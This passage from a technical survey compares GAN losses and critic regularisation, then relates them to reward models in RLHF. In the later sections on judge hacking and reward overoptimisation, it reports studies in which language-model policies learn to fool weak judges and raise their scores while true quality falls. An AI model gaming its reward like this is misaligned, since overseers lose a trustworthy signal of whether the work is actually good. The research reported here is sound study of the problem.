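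Theorists are beginning to study critics that haven't finished training. Work from 2019 showed that training a very simple GAN in many dimensions follows predictable equations and can lead to recovery of the data, oscillation, failure or mode collapse. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) extends this model to data made of several classes and to generators whose variances differ from those of the data. The variances and correlations in the data determine when learning starts, and the mismatch between data and generator determines which final state training reaches. The model follows both networks as they learn from one sample at a time, so it doesn't need to assume an optimal critic. Its networks are far too simple to predict how images look, but the model allows an exact calculation of when a faster critic helps recovery and when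 it prevents it.

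## Comparisons of GAN losses and what practice uses now

If Wasserstein GANs succeeded because they estimate a distance, their loss should produce better images than losses that don't estimate such a distance. By 2018 there were many losses to compare. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic et al., 2018) attributes the "plethora" of proposed losses and constraints partly to the lack of any measure of how GANs fail.

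### Seven losses with equal tuning

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Two used the Wasserstein loss, one with weight clipping and one with the gradient penalty. Two used the saturating and non-saturating losses from the original GAN paper. The other three were the least-squares GAN, DRAGAN and BEGAN. The least-squares GAN trains its discriminator to output 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones, using a squared-error loss. DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty near the real data. BEGAN's discriminator compresses and reconstructs each image, and its score is the reconstruction error.

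All the models except BEGAN used the same pair of network architectures. For each model and dataset, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of learning rate, update frequency and other settings, and kept the one that reached the lowest FID at any point in training. They then trained that combination 50 more times, each from new random weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FID over those runs, excluding outliers.

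| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, saturating | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Original, non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
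| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| Real training images | 1.25 | 2.60 | 5.19 | 2.27 |

The last row gives the FID between training images and test images, which is roughly the best score a generator could get. Lucic and colleagues used 10,000 images per measurement, which raises FID somewhat, so these scores are not comparable with those from studies that used 50,000.

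The gradient penalty had the best score on CelebA and the worst on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any method consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. They attribute this to how heavily scores depend on the settings. The best of 100 scores is usually better than the best of ten, so a weaker method with a large search budget can beat a stronger method with a small one. Good settings also did not always carry over between datasets. When the researchers applied ranges of settings that had worked on Fashion-MNIST to other datasets, the non-saturating GAN still performed well, while the clipped Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to the change.

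The Wasserstein loss did better in the table than that conclusion suggests. On every dataset, one of the two Wasserstein GANs had the lowest mean, though on MNIST the lead was only 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the version with clipping scored 3.3 points better than the non-saturating loss. With about 50 runs each, random starting weights can't explain that gap, but luck in the search for settings could, because each mean comes from a single combination of settings and the Wasserstein loss was tested in two versions. Stanczuk and colleagues cite the study as showing that a well-tuned standard GAN comes very close to one with the gradient penalty. That is fair for CIFAR-10 (58.5 against 55.8) but not for CelebA (55.0 against 30.0).

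This kind of comparison can test whether a training recipe gives good images, but not whether accurate estimates help, because nobody measured the critics' errors. The loss and the control of the critic's slope also changed together. The two Wasserstein GANs share a loss and differ only in how they bound the slope. Their scores were 13.6 points apart on MNIST and 11.3 points apart on CelebA, with a different one ahead on each dataset. Slope control therefore mattered at least as much as most changes of loss. Clipping's respectable score of 41.3 on CelebA also suggests that its complete failure there in the experiments by Mallasto and colleagues came from their settings.

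Lucic and colleagues used one architecture, so their comparison does not cover the case in which Arjovsky and colleagues had claimed a particular advantage for the Wasserstein GAN. Arjovsky and colleagues made a convolutional generator much smaller and removed its batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using batch statistics. The standard GAN failed to learn with this generator, while the Wasserstein GAN still produced images. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks and harder datasets might widen the differences between losses.

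### Limiting the critic's slope under other losses

Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, tested robustness to architecture directly. They had noticed that when a GAN collapsed to a few images, its discriminator often had very steep gradients around some real images. DRAGAN, their method, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\left[(\|\nabla D(x+\delta)\| - 1)^2\right],$$

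where $x$ is a real image and $\delta$ is random noise. This is almost the Wasserstein GAN's gradient penalty, moved to points near real images. As Fedus and colleagues point out, its justification comes from the theory of repeated games and makes no use of an optimal Wasserstein critic.

In experiments by Kodali and colleagues, gradient penalties made training less fragile but did not raise the best score. They drew 100 random pairs of generator and discriminator architectures and trained each on CIFAR-10. The mean Inception Score was 2.91 with the original loss, 3.70 with DRAGAN and 3.49 with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty. The gain from adding a penalty is well beyond chance, unlike the gap between the two penalised methods. On the standard DCGAN architecture, which was designed for stable training, the original loss scored highest. With equal numbers of generator steps, it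 reached 6.3 without any penalty, compared with 6.11 for DRAGAN and 5.99 for the penalised Wasserstein GAN.

The DRAGAN paper tested its penalty on one difficult architecture with five alternative losses, each derived from a different measure of how two distributions differ. All five failed without the penalty, and four trained stably with it. Lucic and colleagues got less favourable results. In their tests, DRAGAN beat the saturating loss on all four datasets but beat the non-saturating loss only on CelebA.

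A penalty discourages steep slopes without forbidding them. Stanczuk and colleagues instead used critics whose architecture guarantees a slope of at most 1, and trained them on a two-dimensional mixture of eight clusters. The samples improved under both the Wasserstein loss and the non-saturating loss, though this is a toy problem judged from plots. A strict limit brings the critic closer to what the theory requires, so the improvement under the Wasserstein loss shows that, in this case at least, successful training did not depend on breaking the Lipschitz constraint.

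Qin, Mitra and Wonka (2018), in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?*, varied the limit itself. They used spectral normalisation and multiplied its usual limit of 1 per layer by a constant. They trained with three standard losses and two that nobody would normally choose, a cosine and an exponential. These are the FID scores on CelebA:

| Loss | Limit 0.25 per layer | Limit 1 | Limit 5 | Limit 50 |
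|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 12.71 | 6.11 | 18.95 | 184.06 |
| Least squares | 12.14 | 5.69 | 12.40 | 399.39 |
| Wasserstein | 17.93 | 9.41 | 9.03 | 7.82 |
| Cosine | 13.93 | 5.20 | 356.70 | 256.44 |
| Exponential | 13.65 | 5.88 | 328.94 | 328.94 |

Even the cosine loss worked with the usual limit, but only the Wasserstein loss still worked when the limit was raised to 50 per layer. With four such layers, the critic's slope can reach $50^4$, or about six million, so its raw estimate of the distance could be wrong by that factor without harming the images. Qin and colleagues explain that a larger slope only rescales the Wasserstein loss, and that this rescaling makes little difference to modern networks and optimisers.

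The proposed explanation for the other losses is that a critic with a limited slope can't give very different scores to different images, so training uses only a short stretch of the loss curve. A short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. For the non-saturating GAN with a limit of 0.25, the slope of the loss stayed between $-0.502$ and $-0.498$, and every sample had almost the same influence. With a limit of 5, the slope ranged from nearly $-1$ to nearly 0, so some samples had full influence and others almost none. The Wasserstein loss is already a straight line, so it doesn't need the limit for this purpose.

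To separate the two effects, Qin and colleagues replaced each loss $L(s)$, where $s$ is the critic's score, with

$$L_\alpha(s) = \frac{L(\alpha s)}{\alpha}.$$

A small $\alpha$ straightens the curve without changing the limit on the critic. At a limit of 50, setting $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ reduced the non-saturating loss's FID on CelebA from 184.06 to 7.05. With the limit kept at 1 and $\alpha$ raised to $10^5$, every loss tested on MNIST failed, with FIDs above 130. In these experiments, limiting the slope helped because it made other losses behave like the Wasserstein loss.

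However, the Wasserstein loss, which is perfectly linear, had the worst score of the five at a limit of 1. The non-saturating loss was still curved at that limit, with a slope that varied from $-0.66$ to $-0.11$. Qin and colleagues attribute the Wasserstein loss's poor score to drift. Adding the same constant to every critic output leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not stop the outputs from drifting.

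### Whether the critic's loss follows image quality

Arjovsky and colleagues found that the critic's loss fell as the images improved, while Stanczuk and colleagues found that it did not. These findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping with a DCGAN on images of bedrooms, while Stanczuk and colleagues used the gradient penalty with networks based on StyleGAN on images of faces. Neither group compared the loss with a numerical score for the images, and Arjovsky and colleagues smoothed their 2017 curves with a median filter.

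The loss curve can easily stay flat while the generator improves. Suppose the critic detects a tenth of the true distance early in training and a fifth later. If the distance halves in the meantime, the reported loss stays the same. Stanczuk and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the loss reflects how well the generator is doing relative to the critic. The penalty's tendency to overestimate the distance can't explain the flat curve, because for an optimal critic the overestimate shrinks along with the distance, which would make the curve fall faster. Weight clipping doesn't prevent the problem, since a clipped critic can also improve during training.

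A more accurate critic would not necessarily give a more useful loss curve. The average face scores better than real faces on small batches, so if the critic measured the batch distance exactly, a perfect generator would have a higher loss than one that produced only the average face.

The original GAN's loss is an even worse guide to image quality, since its curves stayed flat or rose while the samples improved. Researchers now usually judge progress from the samples. Lucic and colleagues, for example, computed FID every five passes through the data and kept the best result.

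### R3GAN

The StyleGAN series, for years the standard basis for image GANs, used the non-saturating loss with a gradient penalty on real images. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, proposed a simpler replacement called R3GAN. Its loss scores real and generated samples in pairs. With higher scores for more realistic samples, the two networks play

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[-\log\left(1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}\right)\right].$$

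A Wasserstein critic maximises the same difference, $D(x) - D(G(z))$, but here it passes through a function that levels off. Once the real sample scores far above the generated one, widening the gap barely improves the discriminator's loss. The loss therefore doesn't measure how far apart the samples are.

The paired, or "relativistic", loss is meant to keep generated samples varied. A standard discriminator needs only one boundary between all real samples and all generated ones, so a generator can achieve a low loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary. The relativistic loss compares each generated sample with particular real ones. Earlier theoretical work showed that this removes the local minima that correspond to missing modes, although gradient descent can still fail to converge.

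For stability, R3GAN adds two penalties on the discriminator's slope:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\|\nabla D(G(z))\|^2.$$

Zero-centred gradient penalties push the critic's slope towards 0, whereas the Wasserstein GAN's penalty pushes it towards 1. The difference matters most when the generator is already perfect. The real and generated distributions are then identical, so any critic's difference of mean scores is 0, which is the correct distance. But the Wasserstein GAN's penalty still pushes the slope towards 1, and that slope moves the generator away from the solution. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proved that, on a simple example, neither the clipped nor the penalised Wasserstein GAN converges with a fixed number of critic updates per generator step. Training with zero-centred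 penalties does converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of their loss on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits. A classifier counts how many combinations the generator produces.

| Loss | Combinations found | Divergence from equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Standard, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
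| Paired, $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |
| Standard, $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |

With the penalties held fixed, changing the loss made a large difference to variety, so the loss can matter more than the earlier comparisons suggested, even when the slope is under control. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures with $R_1$ alone to an overly strong discriminator, which can satisfy a penalty on real images and still behave badly on generated ones, where its gradient exploded. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help, but adding $R_2$ did.

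The effect on image quality was smaller. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52 at 256 by 256 pixels under a short training schedule. Removing its many special features raised the FID to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it to 11.65. Modernising the networks then reduced it to 7.05. The loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after the features were removed, although Huang and colleagues say its stability let them change the networks. They do not report results for the new networks with the old loss, which would have tested that claim.

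After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the same faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better 1.85 on CIFAR-10, but its discriminator includes a network trained on ImageNet, which can lower FID without making the images look better. R3GAN covered more of the data's variety on CIFAR-10, with a recall of 0.57 against 0.47. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

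### Adversarial losses for few-step generators

Adversarial training is now often used to further train diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps, so that they need only one or a few. Training a model to match the many-step result by squared error gives blurry output, because the model minimizes that error by producing the average of the possible images. Adding a discriminator to the training restores the detail.

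Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, used this sequence at a scale far beyond earlier GANs. Their generator and discriminator have about 8 billion weights each, and the generator produces two seconds of 1280 by 720 pixel video in a single step. The loss is the non-saturating one from 2014. Calculating $R_1$ exactly was impractical with their software, so they compared the discriminator's scores on a real sample with and without a little noise:

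$$\left(D(x) - D(x + \sigma n)\right)^2 \approx \sigma^2 \left(n \cdot \nabla D(x)\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is standard normal noise. Averaged over the noise, the right-hand side equals $\sigma^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$, so the term penalises the same slope as $R_1$. Lin and colleagues call it critical for preventing collapse.

"Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation" aims for a strong discriminator. Training all the discriminator's weights gave better quality than freezing some of them, and using features from several layers improved the structure of the images. But direct adversarial training of the diffusion model collapsed, so the paper first trains the generator with squared error and starts adversarial training from that model, whose output is blurry. It also stops image training after 350 generator updates, before quality begins to decline. In the good cases, the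 one-step videos had better detail and realism than those from the original 25-step model, but they had worse structure and matched the text less well.

Two systems from 2026 use different discriminators. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a relativistic discriminator, as R3GAN does, to turn a pretrained audio model into a one-step generator. The discriminator compares real and generated recordings that share a text prompt, with noise added to both. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) restricts the discriminator much more than Lin and colleagues do. Its discriminator consists of a frozen part of the original diffusion model and a few small trainable layers, with spectral normalisation on the convolutions. The stated purpose of the normalisation is to stabilise training, although it could also be used in a Wasserstein critic.

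Developers also add adversarial losses to diffusion models without reducing the number of steps. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) continues training finished models with their ordinary objective plus an adversarial term. The generator's part of that term is $-\mathbb{E}[D(\hat{y})]$ for generated images $\hat{y}$, which is exactly the Wasserstein GAN's generator loss. The discriminator's loss, however, is a hinge:

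$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, 1 - D(y))] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, 1 + D(\hat{y}))].$$

The discriminator's hinge loss falls to zero once every real image $y$ scores at least 1 and every generated image scores at most $-1$. If the real points are at 0 and 1, a discriminator can reach zero loss with the same scores whether the generated points are at 2 and 3 or at 200 and 300, although the Wasserstein-1 distance is 2 in the first case and 249.5 in the second.

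None of the losses in R3GAN, the video generator, *Stable Audio 3* or the pixel diffusion work estimates a Wasserstein distance. Any problems their developers report with a strong discriminator are exploding gradients or collapse, and the usual remedy is to limit the discriminator's slope while keeping the network large.

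## Proxy objectives, and the same question about learned reward models

A proxy objective is a quantity that people optimise because they can't directly measure or optimise what they want. In a Wasserstein GAN, the distance between distributions is a proxy for realistic and varied images, and the critic's score is an estimate of that distance. Developers of language models similarly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Here too, researchers have found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model.

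### How a proxy can fail

A proxy can fail in three ways. The estimate may be noisy, so some options score well by luck. The proxy may estimate the wrong quantity, so even a perfect estimate ranks a worse result above a better one. Or the estimate may be right but give the learner poor gradients, so training makes little progress even on the proxy.

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types. In the regressional type, the measured score is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the true value and the noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with equal spread, an option that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. The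 true value falls short of the score, but choosing options with higher scores still raises it on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. When they are common enough, optimising the score further can be useless or even harmful.

In the extremal type, optimisation reaches a region where the score no longer relates to the goal as it did in the original data. In the causal type, the optimiser's own action breaks that relationship, as when a teacher raises grades by editing them. The adversarial type requires another agent with different goals. It fits GANs loosely at best, because a generator is trained only on its loss.

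| Failure | GAN example | Closest type of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimate | The best FID among 100 settings is partly luck | Regressional |
| Wrong quantity | The exact batch distance ranks an average face above real ones | Extremal |
| Wrong quantity | A fixed noise pattern lowers FID but leaves visible flaws | Causal |
| Poor gradient | A perfect discriminator is flat at the generated samples | None |

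The batch distance counts as extremal because it is a good guide until the generator gets close to the data. In the earlier example, the data lie at the four corners of a square. If a generator always outputs a point 100 units from the centre, moving that point to the centre lowers both the distributional distance and the batch distance. The two distances conflict only over the final improvement, from the centre to the corners.

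None of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types covers poor gradients, because all four describe what happens when someone succeeds in raising the proxy. When the discriminator is flat, the generator never succeeds in raising it.

### A fixed proxy and a retrained critic

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the standard pattern for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and tracked the score it gave a language model as that model was trained against a learned proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ and then fell, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its starting point. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy reward rises.

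In that experiment the proxy stayed fixed, and the harm came from optimising it too far. A GAN critic trains again before every generator step, so the generator can exploit a flaw in the critic only until the critic's updates remove it.

The harm in the estimator-swap experiments also had a different source, since better estimates of the batch distance led to blurry images without any extra generator training. The swap also changed the generator's gradient, but the choice of proxy is enough to explain why more accuracy could hurt. A better estimate of the batch distance helps only if minimizing that distance produces good images. If minimizing it produces averaged images, a less accurate critic may keep the generator from reaching them.

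### How a reward model trains a language model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model $r$ learns to score the preferred answer $y^+$ above the rejected one $y^-$ by minimising

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(y^-) - r(y^+)}\right).$$

This is the same function as R3GAN's paired discriminator loss, with the real image as the preferred answer and the generated image as the rejected one. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

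The language model, called the policy in this setting, then writes answers and learns from their scores. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that it produces answer $y$, the gradient of its average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[(r(y) - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward for that prompt. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

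The reward model's gradient does not appear in this formula because text consists of discrete words and can't be shifted slightly toward a higher score. Errors in the scores affect the policy directly because it is trained on the scores themselves, whereas a GAN generator is trained only on the critic's gradient.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of the T5 language model to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that had been trained for 2 to 5,730 steps. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause the language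 model to overfit.

The evidence that accuracy causes harm is weak. Three other reward models scored the results, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were barely better than those of the best reward models in the test. Also, when researchers compare many reward models, the winner will usually not be the most accurate one, even if accuracy makes no difference. The study does suggest that a few points of accuracy matter less than people had assumed.

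Chen and colleagues also compared the rewards that the best-performing and the most accurate reward models gave during training. The best performer's rewards varied more than the most accurate model's on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality. A later theory centers on this variation.

### Accurate rewards that are too similar

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that a policy is likely to give. For a prompt $x$, the reward variance is

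$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time and a terrible one almost never. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.99 and $-1$ ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.000025. Scores of 1, 0 and $-1$ give the same ranking but a variance of 0.25, which is 10,000 times as high.

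Razin and colleagues proved that low variance makes learning slow, no matter how accurate the ranking is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, averaged over the training prompts. In the example, the minimum time is about 22 times longer with the closely spaced scores. This bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

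They also proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and a far less accurate one with which training raises it quickly. The inaccurate model can rank almost every pair of answers wrongly, as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest. This second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and both theorems assume exact gradients.

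In the main experiment, the policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B, and another reward model served as the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by reducing the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

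| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's answers and $-0.51$ with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer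 training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

The five learned models rank the same by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The case that variance matters separately therefore depends on the two perfectly accurate rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance. They also note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

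High variance alone is not enough either. A second experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model with the highest variance gave the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

### Errors that speed up learning

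Some errors in a reward can help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer. Under policy gradient training, each answer's score grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r),$$

so a common answer of middling quality can grow faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all the others have a reward of $-1$. The mediocre answer's score then grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's.

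Shang and colleagues ran this kind of simulation with rewards of 1, 0.8 and $-1$. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled there. When they wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of $-1$, the policy moved straight to the best one. They proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward that gave half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only the easier one, while an all-or-nothing reward could teach it to satisfy both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

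Shang and colleagues then trained four language models, each with 13 reward models, to see whether accuracy predicts the gain in true reward. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores some errors likely to be harmless. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

### Where better reward models do help

The strongest evidence in favour of accuracy comes from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. A reward model's average score on their accuracy benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. Best-of-N uses no gradient, so low variance can't slow it down. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward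 model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Accuracy predicted much less when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-weight policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on their tests. The least accurate reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preferences. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the older RewardBench correlate negatively with the performance of trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual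 preferences, reports that its scores match the performance of trained policies much better than those of other benchmarks.

Other work from 2026 shows that accuracy can limit the damage from a faulty reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The reward came from frozen language models that judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. Wang measured a judge's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairs of judge and policy, this accuracy correlated at $-0.69$ with how thoroughly the policy eventually fooled the judge.

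The smaller model's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33% under the best judge but fell to 9% under a weaker judge from the same family, which came to accept virtually every answer. Better judges prevented such a drop, but no judge raised either model's accuracy by more than four percentage points, whereas rewards based on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

In two studies of open-ended tasks, stronger judges produced better policies. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) compares eight versions of a reward that comes from a second language model. The trained policy beat its starting model in 70.0% of comparisons when the largest second model supplied the reward, and in 55.8% when the second model had random weights. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before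 scoring with judges that don't. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak score from a much larger judge, but both groups' scores fell with further training.

A judge can also apply the wrong standard accurately. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, describes training on medical answers that a judge marks against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend, but judges that compared whole answers without the list still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. More accurate marking could not correct for what the list left out, much as computing a batch distance exactly does not fix a poor choice of distance.

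*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their choices, one with 14 billion weights and one with 32 billion. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Training with the smaller model steadily improved a policy, while training with the larger one made the policy collapse even as its reward kept rising. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has a good reason for a correct choice. The larger model more often chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply for its bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had unsound explanations, compared with 40% for the smaller model.

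Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. The share of choices that were both correct and soundly explained correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The weak correlation for accuracy is partly because accuracy varied little between the models, from 73% to 76% on one benchmark. The stronger correlation depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them.

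### What carries over from GANs

A reward model with low variance is the most direct parallel to a perfect discriminator. Both can separate good samples from bad ones without error and still give the learner almost no gradient, so testing accuracy alone would miss the problem in either field.

The blurry averages have no parallel in reward models, because a reward model scores each answer separately and doesn't have to match a small batch of generated samples with a small batch of real ones. The answer with the highest true reward is by definition the best one, so a perfectly accurate reward model can slow or stall learning, but it doesn't make a worse answer the goal, whereas the exact batch distance can make worse samples the goal. However, rewarding individual answers doesn't encourage variety. Without a penalty for moving away from its starting point, a policy does best by repeating its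 highest-scoring answer, while a GAN critic can learn to penalise repetition.

Retraining is the other main difference. If a reward model stays fixed, its accuracy on a benchmark may not last, because training changes the answers it has to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee good results. *No Free Checker* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where a program that agrees with people about ordinary attempts at a task can fail on those that training produces.

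Several methods now apply this kind of retraining to language models and related systems. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) presents it as a response to fixed reward models whose training data no longer resemble what the policy writes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's answers from human ones. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a discriminator trains alongside a policy that plays chords with a musician, and adds a reward for sounding like the real data. This helps keep the policy from exploiting its other rewards, but the changing reward makes training less stable.

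The question of how well to train a critic also applies to such a discriminator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per policy step leaves the reward noisy and easy to exploit. The method therefore uses several updates per step, as Arjovsky and colleagues did for the Wasserstein critic. It also reuses old examples and caps extreme rewards.

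These discriminators need a supply of good examples to use in place of real images. Human preferences are harder to keep up to date, since people would have to keep comparing the policy's newest answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) and *EvoLM* (2026) avoid this by retraining a model that writes the marking criteria, while a separate language model applies them. In *EvoLM*, the language model that applies the criteria stays frozen, so a policy could still learn to exploit its mistakes.
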